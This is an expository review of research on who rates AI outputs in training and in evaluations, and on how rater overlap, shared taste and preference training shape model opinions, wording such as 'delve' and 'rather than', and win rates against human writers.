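| Usefulness | Follow the user's intention | Make a thoughtful attempt to help | Not asked |
| Accuracy | Avoid false or misleading claims | Check facts and never reward falsehoods | Not asked |
| Length | Avoid rambling and repetition | Avoid needless chatter | Not asked |
| Manner | Respond as a good customer assistant would | Be polite and humble, and don't pose as a person | Which answer looks more like a real user's? |
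| Overall preference | Weigh the criteria and rank the responses | Use overall judgment | Which answer would you like or endorse? |

The instructions conflict most over manner. Anthropic's workers learned to penalize an assistant that mentioned its family or pets, but a personal story may be what makes an answer look like a real user wrote it. A model trained under Anthropic's guide could therefore do badly on the students' first question for reasons unrelated to quality.

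Students used their own criteria to decide which answer they would endorse, so shared instructions would explain little of a model's win on that question. The win could still come from a taste that the students and the training raters have in common. The researchers also put both questions on the same page. They told students to treat them separately, but looking for the human answer may have influenced which answer students endorsed.

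Other evaluations leave out a criterion that developers usually train for, such as correctness. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators read a description of a user and then compared two models' responses to programming requests. The researchers told them that correctness was not the criterion and asked which response better served that user, considering qualities such as clarity, tone and mental effort. A model that had learned to write more accurate code would get no direct credit for it, so its result could understate the benefit of training.

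## Who rates in published comparisons of AI and people

Researchers who compare AI with human writers usually describe their evaluation raters at least briefly. A reader also needs a description of the model's training raters to tell whether the two groups are similar. Most public information about training raters comes from three papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2020 and 2022.

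### The training raters of 2020 to 2022

OpenAI sent voluntary, anonymous surveys to the labelers on its summarization and InstructGPT projects. Anthropic surveyed its regular workforce of about 30 crowdworkers, who received the high-priority tasks, and a larger group of crowdworkers who mainly tried to provoke the model into harmful responses. The table converts OpenAI's percentages into numbers of people because the groups were small and some respondents skipped questions.

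| | OpenAI summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) | Anthropic's regular workers (2022) | Anthropic's other workers (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of workers | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | Upwork, Scale AI | Upwork, US Mechanical Turk | US Mechanical Turk |
| Respondents | 21 | 19 | 28 | 115 |
| Nationality | 9 of 20 American, 6 Filipino | 4 of 18 Filipino, 4 Bangladeshi, 3 American | Not asked | Not asked |
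| Age | 9 of 21 in their twenties | 14 of 19 under 35 | 13 of 28 under 35 | 29 of 115 under 35 |
| University degree | 18 of 21 | 17 of 19 | 20 of 28 | 74 of 115 |

Most respondents in every group had a degree, but the groups differed in other ways. OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI for both Stiennon et al. and InstructGPT, but Americans fell from nearly half of the respondents in the first to a sixth in the second. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers were "more likely to be White and American", while more than half of the InstructGPT respondents described themselves as Southeast Asian. In Anthropic's larger group, about four in five were white and only a quarter were under 35. A study that recruits Americans on a crowd platform therefore draws on people much like Anthropic's workers, but not especially like InstructGPT's.

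The InstructGPT figures are a rough guide even to that one team, because only 19 of the about 40 contractors Ouyang and colleagues hired answered the survey. The share of the team under 35 could be anywhere from 35%, if none of the other 21 were that young, to 88%, if all of them were.

The surveys also count each person once, although some people supplied far more data than others. Anthropic's regular workers came in about equal numbers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a given week. The Mechanical Turk workers chose to do more tasks, and Anthropic paid them by the task, which encouraged shorter conversations. Anthropic did not break its survey down by platform, so the results may not reflect the people who made most of the comparisons.

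### Training data from Prolific and YouGov

Some newer preference datasets come from platforms that also supply participants for surveys and experiments. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes two efforts to recruit people missing from earlier datasets. The team behind PRISM, the dataset later used for PRISM-X, recruited Prolific workers from 33 underrepresented countries. Meta recruited 15,000 people in five countries through the polling company YouGov for its Community Alignment dataset. The paper notes that many preference judgments still come from a very small pool of annotators, sometimes inside the developer's own organization.

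Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, give a detailed account of how they chose their raters. They wanted to train AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, not to reveal private information. Raters recruited on Prolific read about a situation, compared two versions of an action such as an email, and chose the better one. The researchers accepted only people who met all of these conditions:

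- an undergraduate degree or higher
- fluent English
- an age of at least 21
- at least 200 earlier submissions on Prolific
- an approval rate of at least 99%, meaning that researchers had accepted nearly all of their past work

The final dataset has 599 raters from more than 20 countries, who had together completed at least 119,800 earlier submissions. OpenAI had selected its contractors partly for agreeing with its own staff. The Prolific filters are a similar but weaker form of selection. They favor people who follow instructions carefully, because a rater with a 99% approval rate has rarely had work rejected by other researchers.

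The researchers also influenced the judgments while collecting them. If a rater marked only one response as leaking private information and then preferred that response, the website warned them. An AI model checked the raters' written explanations, and the researchers removed those whose explanations they confirmed were poor.

Each person could judge only six pairs for PrivacyAlign, less than 0.2% of its 3,516 judgments. By contrast, about 20 people had supplied 80% of Anthropic's data at one stage. A model trained on the PrivacyAlign data can hardly learn an individual rater's quirks, but it can still learn preferences common among experienced, English-speaking graduates on Prolific.

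The same pool of Prolific raters judged both the 1,150 pairs intended for training and the 200 intended for testing, so the test pairs can't show whether a trained model has learned a taste those raters share. Tamber and colleagues also tested their models on two benchmarks built by other researchers. On one, a small model leaked private information 49.3% of the time before training and 38.3% after. AI models labeled that benchmark, so the raters' shared taste can't directly explain the improvement. The researchers treat the result only as supporting evidence because they found errors in the labels.

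### What developers disclose

Much less is public about the people who train the best-known commercial models. Lambert writes that preference collection is among the most opaque parts of RLHF and that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. One reason is that vendors' default contract terms often forbid the buyer from publishing what it makes with the data. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models are NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

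Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their flagship models. Twelve of these indicators concern how a company acquired its data, and three of the twelve concern people:

- the main sources of new data made by humans
- the instructions that the company gave for producing it
- where the workers are, how the company pays them and what protections they have

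On average, companies met 31% of the twelve indicators. Mistral, xAI and Midjourney met none, so they did not adequately disclose any of the three kinds of information about workers. OpenAI met one, so it fell short on at least two of the three kinds. Anthropic met three, and Google and Meta met four each, but these totals don't show which ones. IBM met all twelve, which shows that a company can disclose this information.

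Even a perfect score would not show whether the groups overlap, because the index does not cover how many workers there were, how old or educated they were, or whether any of them also judged the finished model. Its "train-test overlap" indicator, which no company met, refers to test questions in the training data, not to people.

Disclosure also seems to be getting worse. Seven companies prepared reports for the 2025 index, down from 14 the year before, and the average score fell from 58 to about 41. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and the list of companies, which may explain part of the fall.

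A data vendor's client list is weak evidence that its workers trained a particular model. Lambert reports that some data companies have publicly listed customers they never worked with.

### Who judged the published comparisons

The table covers six comparisons of AI and human writing. The third column gives what is known about any connection between the people who judged the texts and the people who trained the model.

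| Comparison | Who judged | Connection with the training raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's larger summarizer and Reddit authors (2020) | Contractors whom OpenAI had trained to agree with its researchers | Same workforce | Raters chose the model about 70% of the time |
| Anthropic's assistant and professional writers (2022) | Crowdworkers whom Anthropic had picked for the quality of their conversations | Same workforce | Raters chose the model 56% of the time |
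| ChatGPT and physicians answering patients (2023) | Licensed health professionals | None known | Raters chose ChatGPT 79% of the time |
| ChatGPT and famous poets (2024) | People who mostly read little poetry | Unknown | Raters tended to prefer ChatGPT's poems |
| ChatGPT and medical journal titles | 21 raters | Unknown | Raters chose the AI title 62% of the time |
| AI and human weight-loss coaching messages | Study participants | Unknown | Participants rated the human messages slightly more helpful |

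Only the two comparisons that developers ran themselves have a documented connection between the people who trained the model and the people who rated it. Outside researchers ran the others, and they could not have checked for a connection because they did not know who had trained the model.

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran the poetry comparison. According to Nature Asia, 1,634 participants in the authorship test tried to tell ChatGPT's poems from those of poets such as Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath. In a separate test, people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, on 14 qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, notes that 90.4% of participants read poetry a few times a year at most, and that two-thirds knew nothing about their assigned poet. Those figures probably describe the authorship test, since the raters had no assigned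 poet, but nothing suggests that the raters read poetry more often.

Porter and Machery suggest that people without the time or interest for close analysis preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. Davis, a computer scientist, agrees, although he considers the human poems far better. If they are right, the raters only needed to share with ChatGPT's training raters a liking for text they could easily follow, which most readers may have. The choice of human poets probably mattered too, since Davis thinks that more accessible ones, such as Robert Frost or Rudyard Kipling, might have done better.

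*Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* compared AI and human titles, using 50 titles from ten leading journals of general internal medicine. Of the 21 raters, 16 preferred the AI titles overall and five preferred the human ones. Even if the raters were a random sample of a larger population, anywhere from about 55% to 89% of that population could plausibly favor the AI titles. With a few more raters like those five, the result could have been nearly a tie.

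In the second phase of *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, participants rated the human messages as slightly more helpful than the AI messages. The difference was statistically significant, though both had a median score of 4. The AI messages had improved considerably since the first phase, while the human ones had not. The result could mean that the participants' tastes differed from those of the model's training raters, or only that the human messages were better.

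### Professionals who preferred AI

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum*, published by John Ayers and colleagues in 2023, is the clearest case of AI winning with raters who were unlike crowdworkers. The study took 195 Reddit questions that a verified physician had answered there and had ChatGPT answer them too. Three licensed health professionals judged each pair of answers without knowing who had written which, and they preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 judgments.

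These raters belonged to the research team and worked in fields such as pediatrics and oncology. They almost certainly had not rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI, and OpenAI did not seek out physicians when it recruited its own raters. So the first premise of the argument about overlap seems to fail here, both for the individual raters and for the pools they came from.

It is harder to rule out that the evaluators and the people who trained ChatGPT had similar tastes. ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' averaged 52, and most groups of raters studied so far prefer longer answers. If length explained part of the result, the cause would be a bias common to both groups, not overlap between them. The physicians had also been writing free advice on a public forum, so their short replies may not represent what they could have written with more time.

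Professional judges have also favored AI in literature, but under narrower conditions. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers with graduate training in writing came to prefer AI prose after researchers trained the model on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

Using a panel of professionals was a good safeguard against overlap when crowdworkers supplied most of the training data. It is a weaker safeguard now that vendors such as Scale AI also recruit specialists. If a developer had hired clinicians to rate medical answers, a later panel of clinicians would come from a similar pool, even if none of the panelists had worked for the developer. Researchers who use experts could ask them whether they have been paid to train AI.

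### Shared platforms and shared people

The same platforms have supplied raters for both training and evaluation. Mechanical Turk offered surveys as well as AI training tasks such as Anthropic's. Prolific supplied the training data for PRISM and PrivacyAlign, and Kumar and colleagues used it to evaluate the ComPO models. This doesn't show that the same people did both kinds of work, and researchers who recruit independently of one another rarely have a way to check.

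A rough calculation shows how many people two unrelated studies might share. If each study recruits at random from the same eligible members of a platform, the expected number of people in both is

(raters in the first study × raters in the second study) / eligible members

Suppose 599 people supplied a model's training data, as in PrivacyAlign, and another team later recruits 300 people to judge the model. The numbers of eligible members below are invented.

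| Eligible members | Expected number of people in both studies | Share of the evaluation raters |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000, all equally active | 9 | 3% |
| 20,000, with 2,000 very active members filling half the places in each study | 25 | 8% |
| 2,000, all equally active | 90 | 30% |

Some members of a platform take part far more often than others, so requiring 200 earlier submissions, as in the second row, leaves a smaller, busier group. The third row shows what could happen if both teams also required a degree, fluent English and a near-perfect approval rate. Researchers use these filters to get careful answers, but the filters also make it more likely that the same people will appear in both studies.

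Even so, if the training data came from hundreds of people, having some of them also rate the model would probably have little effect on the result. If 8% of the evaluation raters had helped train the model, and they were 10 points more likely than the others to choose its text, its overall win rate would rise by only 0.8 points. With 30%, it would rise by 3 points. The effect could be large only if a small workforce both supplied the training data and judged the model, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic.

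Shared taste could have a larger effect than shared raters, because it applies to all the evaluation raters, not just the few who took part in both studies. But recruitment records can't establish that the two groups have similar taste, and the surveys show only how similar their reported characteristics are.

Raters' use of AI could also make their choices more alike. Tamber and colleagues built AI assistance into their rating task to help people notice details they had missed. Raters first recorded a preference and explained it, so that the AI could not influence their initial answer. The website then showed them an AI-written list of the information in each response, and they could change their answer. The researchers told the AI model not to judge privacy.

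If crowdworkers in both training and evaluation privately asked the same chatbot which response is better, their choices could agree for that reason. The agreement would look like a taste shared by two groups of people, and readers could not detect the chatbot's influence from the platform's name or a survey of the raters' age and education.

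## Whether tuned models share the opinions and wording of their annotators

The second premise of the argument about overlap is that preference training moves a model toward its training raters' taste. For opinions, the claim largely goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared models' answers to survey questions with those of the American public. OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback answered most like liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. The researchers pointed out that these groups resembled the contractors who had trained InstructGPT.

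### OpinionQA and its alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, religion and privacy, with the answers of thousands of respondents. They sorted the respondents into 60 groups by traits such as age, income, religion and politics. They then tested four base models and five tuned models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

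The models did not write out their answers. The researchers showed each model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave each letter as the next piece of text. They set aside the option to refuse and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%. This gave them a distribution of answers for the model, which they could compare with the distribution for any group of people. The alignment score for a model and a group is

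average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that would turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to W, and moving them by two adds 0.2. Suppose 40% of a group answer "a great deal", 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all". If a model puts all its probability on "a great deal", W is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. With four options, the largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 0.67. If the model puts everything on "not at all", W is 2 and the score is 0.33. Identical distributions score 1.

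### How tuning changed the scores

The table gives the scores of eight of the models with two political groups.

| Model | Type | Liberals | Very conservative people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada | Base | 0.798 | 0.811 | −0.013 |
| OpenAI text-ada-001 | Tuned | 0.696 | 0.702 | −0.006 |
| OpenAI davinci | Base | 0.774 | 0.772 | 0.002 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 0.715 | 0.697 | 0.018 |
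| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 0.767 | 0.734 | 0.033 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 0.721 | 0.661 | 0.060 |
| AI21 j1-grande | Base | 0.786 | 0.805 | −0.019 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 0.788 | 0.778 | 0.010 |

The base model davinci was about equally close to both groups, while the later text-davinci-003 was clearly closer to liberals. On a question with four options, the difference of 0.060 is just under a fifth of a step between neighboring answers. Davinci was also closer to people who had not finished high school (0.801) than to postgraduates (0.775), while text-davinci-003 was closer to postgraduates (0.716) than to people who had not finished high school (0.684).

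The opinions of text-davinci-003 were further than davinci's from those of every political group, including liberals. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, whereas real groups are divided even on questions where most members agree. For example, its answers showed over 99% approval of Joe Biden.

To separate certainty from political direction, the researchers adjusted each group's answers so that almost everyone in the group gave its most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the adjusted views of liberals and moderates. The model therefore did lean toward liberals, but its answers resembled an exaggerated version of liberal opinion more than the range of views liberals hold.

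### The match with InstructGPT's labelers

Santurkar and colleagues write that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the InstructGPT labelers, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. The models matched people aged 65 and over poorly, and InstructGPT had almost no labelers of that age. The researchers warn in a footnote that they cannot conclude that their method recovers the makeup of the rater pool, because OpenAI has not disclosed the data or workforce behind its commercial models.

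The age result does not fit the explanation that a shortage of older labelers caused the poor match with older people. Davinci, which had no labelers, scored 0.795 with people under 30 and 0.770 with people 65 and over. The tuned model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.700 and 0.698. Under that explanation, tuning should have widened the gap between the age groups, but the gap almost disappeared.

OpenAI's survey of its labelers didn't ask about politics or income, so the model's opinions can't be matched to theirs on either. The labelers may have been liberal, but no published figure shows it. They probably weren't wealthy by American standards. Text-davinci-003's opinions were closest to those of Americans with family incomes of $100,000 or more, and few contractors in the Philippines or Bangladesh are likely to have earned that much.

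Another problem is that OpinionQA contains only the opinions of people living in the United States, while many of the labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi. An educated Filipino may agree with liberal Americans about climate change and with conservative ones about religion. Text-davinci-003 matched conservatives better on religion, which is consistent with such a workforce but also with many other explanations. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to give the labelers the same survey.

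The description "liberal, educated and wealthy" could equally fit the staff of an AI company in San Francisco. OpenAI's researchers guided the labelers closely, so any opinions the model got from people may have come from the researchers through the labelers.

Some of the difference from davinci may also come from pretraining, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a different base model, code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 was an improved version of text-davinci-002. Preference training is unlikely to explain the whole shift, because text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 already leaned toward liberals, and Santurkar and colleagues list both as trained on human-written example answers without preference training.

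AI21's tuned model is the closest thing to a second case, and the researchers found that it behaved much like the base models. It still scored higher with people who had not finished high school (0.812) than with postgraduates (0.789). Its political scores moved toward liberals, by about half as much as the scores changed between davinci and text-davinci-003. AI21 had published little about how it tuned the model or who supplied the data, so the case doesn't show whether there is a link to raters. OpenAI's smallest tuned model, text-ada-001, did not come to favor liberals either.

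Finally, answering a multiple-choice question differs from holding a conversation. Developers train chat models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but text-davinci-003 assigned only 2% probability to the option to refuse. Santurkar and colleagues call it an open question whether the same opinions would appear in open-ended answers.

### Reward models that match other groups

A reward model should give a more direct view of raters' opinions than a finished chatbot, because developers fit it to the raters' choices. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. Each model scored every answer to a question, and a softmax turned the scores into probabilities. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle then used the same alignment score as Santurkar and colleagues.

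The reward models agreed best with people from the American South who had less formal education, and relatively well with people who earned less than $30,000 and those who chose "other" as their political party. These groups are nearly the opposite of the ones text-davinci-003 matched best.

Elle also ranked the 60 groups by their alignment with each of the seven models, and the rankings were similar. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.67 across pairs of models. Agreement was strong for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) but weaker for education (0.42) and region (0.45), the two traits behind the finding about the South.

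The seven reward models ranked the groups similarly, even though their preference data came from very different sources. Three came from OpenAssistant, an open project that relied on volunteers, while Starling and UltraRM learned at least partly from the judgments of AI models. Nothing suggests that any of the seven relied on Southerners who had left school early. If the models had simply recorded their raters' opinions, their rankings should have differed, so something other than the raters must explain much of the similarity.

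The base model is the most likely source of the reward models' opinions. Preference data contains few questions like Pew's, so training a language model into a reward model may leave its opinions mostly unchanged. Santurkar and colleagues' appendix supports this explanation. Davinci best matched people who had not finished high school among education groups, the lowest earners among income groups, the South among regions and "other" among parties. Elle's reward models also matched these four groups relatively well.

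A second possible explanation is that the alignment score depends on how certain a model is. For example, two groups could favor the same answer to a yes-or-no question, one by 60% to 40% and the other by 80% to 20%.

| Model's answer | Score with the 60–40 group | Score with the 80–20 group |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 100% for the more popular answer | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A model that spreads its probability evenly across the answers appears closer to a group whose members disagree. The base models probably did this. They put 13 to 21% on the option to refuse, which people chose only 1.5% of the time, and an even split among five options would give it 20%. If less-educated and poorer respondents are more divided in their answers, base models and reward models would match them best without sharing their views. This could also explain why the order reversed in text-davinci-003, whose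 probabilities were much more concentrated and which would therefore appear closer to groups that mostly agree. It cannot explain the whole political lean, since very conservative people presumably have firm views too, and text-davinci-003 matched them worst of all the political groups.

Reinforcement learning can turn a mild preference into near certainty. If the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight β, the optimal model multiplies the initial odds of one response over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their rewards. Suppose d is 0.5, so that raters would choose the first response 62% of the time, and the language model initially gives each response 50%. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 148, and the model gives the first response more than 99% of the time. A chatbot could therefore express extreme opinions even if the reward model used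 to train it encoded only mild preferences.

The two papers are compatible because they tested different models at different stages of training. Elle did not train language models with the seven reward models, so it is unclear whether chatbots trained with them would have resembled text-davinci-003. Together, the papers show that tuning can change a model's opinions, but they provide little evidence that the new opinions are those of the raters.

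### "Delve" and human feedback

Few people who compare chat models ask them about politics, so a shared taste in words could affect win rates more than shared opinions do. Chat models are known for overusing certain words. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause. They kept the 21 that ChatGPT-3.5 also used far more than human authors did, including "delves", "underscores" and "surpasses".

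Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the stage of training at which models start to overuse certain words. They gave the base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The tuned version had gone through instruction tuning and DPO. It used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

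Developers change several things when they tune a model, so this comparison does not isolate the raters' influence. To test whether raters like these words, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire. About 90% were in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia. They read pairs of abstracts that the tuned Llama had written on the same subject and at similar length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that tuning had made more common, and the other had few. Juzek and Ward removed any abstract with the 21 best-known words, since people might recognize those as signs of AI.

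Participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report the difference from 50% as highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person gave about 19. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and between pairs of abstracts, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points. The plausible range is therefore about 49% to 56%, so the participants may have had no preference.

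If the preference is real, training could still amplify it. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the language model would go from using the favored wording half the time to using it 72% of the time. Raters might barely notice a word that their choices had made more common.

Raters' preferences also depended on the word. Participants chose the wordier abstract 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. In an earlier experiment with 201 people in India, participants chose the version without the overused words about 58% of the time when the other version had "delve" in its first sentence, but had no clear preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that people had learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. If so, a model trained on preferences collected before that association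 spread could later lose votes for using the same word, even with raters from the same pool.

### Whether the words come from African English

There is only poor evidence for the popular explanation that ChatGPT often uses "delve" because it picked up the English of its annotators. Alex Hern of *The Guardian* proposed this in April 2024. He wrote that companies had hired workers in Africa to train their models, and that "delve" was much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. If he were right, this would be a clear case of a model acquiring its annotators' taste.

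Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a large collection of online news from many countries and found "delve into" most often in several Asian varieties of English, such as those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not among the top countries. Across the collection, the phrase's frequency stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 per million words from 2018 to 2022, then rose to 4.7 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The country ranking may be partly based on articles written with ChatGPT's help, so it may not reflect local usage alone.

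In their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward checked all 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which covers national varieties of the language, and found no variety in which the words were especially common. But most of the corpus's national collections have only about a million words. If "delve" occurs once or twice per million words, a collection that size would contain one or two examples, too few to tell whether Nigerians use it twice as often as Americans.

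Neither check examined business English, which was the basis of Hern's claim, so they neither support nor disprove it. What is known about the workers also gives it little support. No African nationality was among the most common in OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT labelers. According to a 2023 report in *Time*, OpenAI did employ workers in Kenya, but to make ChatGPT less toxic, which need not involve teaching it how to write.

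Instructions may also limit how much of their own English workers pass on to a model. Ugwuanyi describes interviews with annotators in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines, Nigeria and the United States, who felt constrained by strict quality rules based on Western norms. A Nigerian annotator who has to reward standard American English may pass on very little Nigerian English.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) ranked the words that AI models overuse in each language. In English, "emphasize" appeared 5,180 times in the AI-written text and 16 times in the human text. Several languages' lists included words for emphasis, importance, and care or rigor. A regional variety of English could not directly explain a similar habit in other languages, although a model might carry its English habits over into them.

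Juzek and Ward suggest two explanations that do not depend on nationality. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the raters may have favored the vocabulary of their generation. Alternatively, tired raters skimming unfamiliar text may treat formal words as a sign of quality. The 2025 experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because it had no comparison group of older raters, raters from richer countries or raters with more time.

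The last explanation matters most for overlap. If skimming makes people reward impressive words, evaluation raters who work quickly will reward them too, whatever country they come from, while careful readers might not. Two pools of similar people could then differ in taste because they work differently.

### Wording in 2026 models

"Delve" is an old example. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence up to October 1, 2026, found few comparable measurements of the newest models. According to the review, a model's wording may not reflect its raters' taste because developers can correct a habit after training. On September 25, for example, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a less repetitive version under the same name. Users may therefore not know which version they are judging.

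In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one of the few recent measurements, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the phrase "rather than", which some readers now regard as a mark of AI writing, in research papers on language technology from 2019 and 2026. They then gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from each year and had them write full papers. The table shows how often the phrase appeared per 1,000 words in the originals and in the models' first drafts.

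| Author of the text | Based on 2019 papers | Based on 2026 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |

The habit is recent. GPT-4o, from 2024, used the phrase no more often than authors did in 2019, while GPT-6 Sol used it about 18 times as often. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also used it in nearly every paper, though less than the two newer OpenAI models. Researchers probably wrote the 2026 papers with help from models like these, which would explain why the phrase was so much more common in them than in the 2019 papers.

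Zamaraeva and colleagues also examined four public preference datasets, two of choices made by people and two of choices made by AI models. They report that raters favor responses containing the construction and that open reward models score it highly. Telling a model to be honest made it use the construction more, so both instructions and raters can affect wording.

Some researchers suspect that tuned models' habit of setting a claim against an alternative comes from raters judging responses in pairs. Such a phrase can make a single answer seem careful. A rater comparing two short answers may see it once and reward it, but someone reading a long paper may see it dozens of times. Two of the researchers read examples without knowing where they came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but about one in ten of those from 2026. They seldom agreed on which ones, but each found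 at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers.

If they are right, the same person could like the phrase as a rater and dislike it as a reader. Evaluation raters who also compare short answers would reward it too, even if they were from another country and had never seen the training instructions. The overlap would come from the shared task, and win rates from such a test would not predict how people respond to the model over months of use.

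However, models do not always use a phrase more because raters like it. The researchers ran the same writing task with three versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published each stage of its training. The model used the phrase at no higher a rate after preference training, or after further reinforcement learning, than after supervised training. Tülu 3 is a small model based on a 2024 version of Llama, and it wrote much shorter papers than requested, so a larger model might have behaved differently. Only the commercial models used the phrase heavily. Their developers have not published the preference data, so outsiders cannot tell whether those raters rewarded the phrase more strongly or the companies trained harder on a similar preference.

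## What happens to a model when different groups supply the feedback

Comparing a finished model's opinions with its raters' can't isolate the effect of their feedback, because developers also use different base models, example answers and training methods. An experiment can remove most of these differences by training copies of one model on feedback from different groups and keeping everything else the same. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2024. Other experiments have kept the feedback fixed and changed the base model or the stage of training, which shows how much of a model's outlook comes from sources other than its raters.

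### Models tuned on one group's ratings

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot responses to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, so some were offensive.

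Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, meaning how well a response recognizes and considers the user's feelings, the odds of a higher rating were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals and 44% higher for Black participants than for White participants.

The researchers then used DPO to tune separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from both groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the tuned models' responses from 0 to 1.

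| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the seven models, but they varied in size relative to the effect of tuning. Tuning on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised that score by 0.083 over the untuned models, and the gap between liberal and conservative feedback was more than half that gain. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between female and male feedback.

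Group differences in one quality did not carry over to the other. Models tuned on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness, and models tuned on ratings from liberal, conservative, White and Black participants did not differ significantly in toxicity. The two qualities were still related, since tuning on toxicity ratings also raised emotional awareness by 0.068.

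All seven models learned from the same people, so the results could still be specific to those raters, even though testing several models makes it less likely that they are specific to one model. The study's 138 Black participants supplied 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Agreement within the groups was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. Two random halves of the liberal raters might therefore also have produced somewhat different models, but the researchers do not report such a comparison.

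Conservative and Black raters gave higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their feedback scored lower on it. Generous raters may approve of responses that stricter raters reject, which would teach a model a lower standard. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's scoring may reflect an idea of emotional awareness closer to that of liberal and White raters. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time, but their own idea of emotional awareness may have been similar. Conservatives might have found the model tuned on their ratings more emotionally aware than the one tuned on liberals' ratings.

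### Rating scales and disagreement

Ali and colleagues found larger effects when they changed how they turned ratings into training data. The table shows how much tuning on toxicity ratings lowered the models' toxicity.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
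| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
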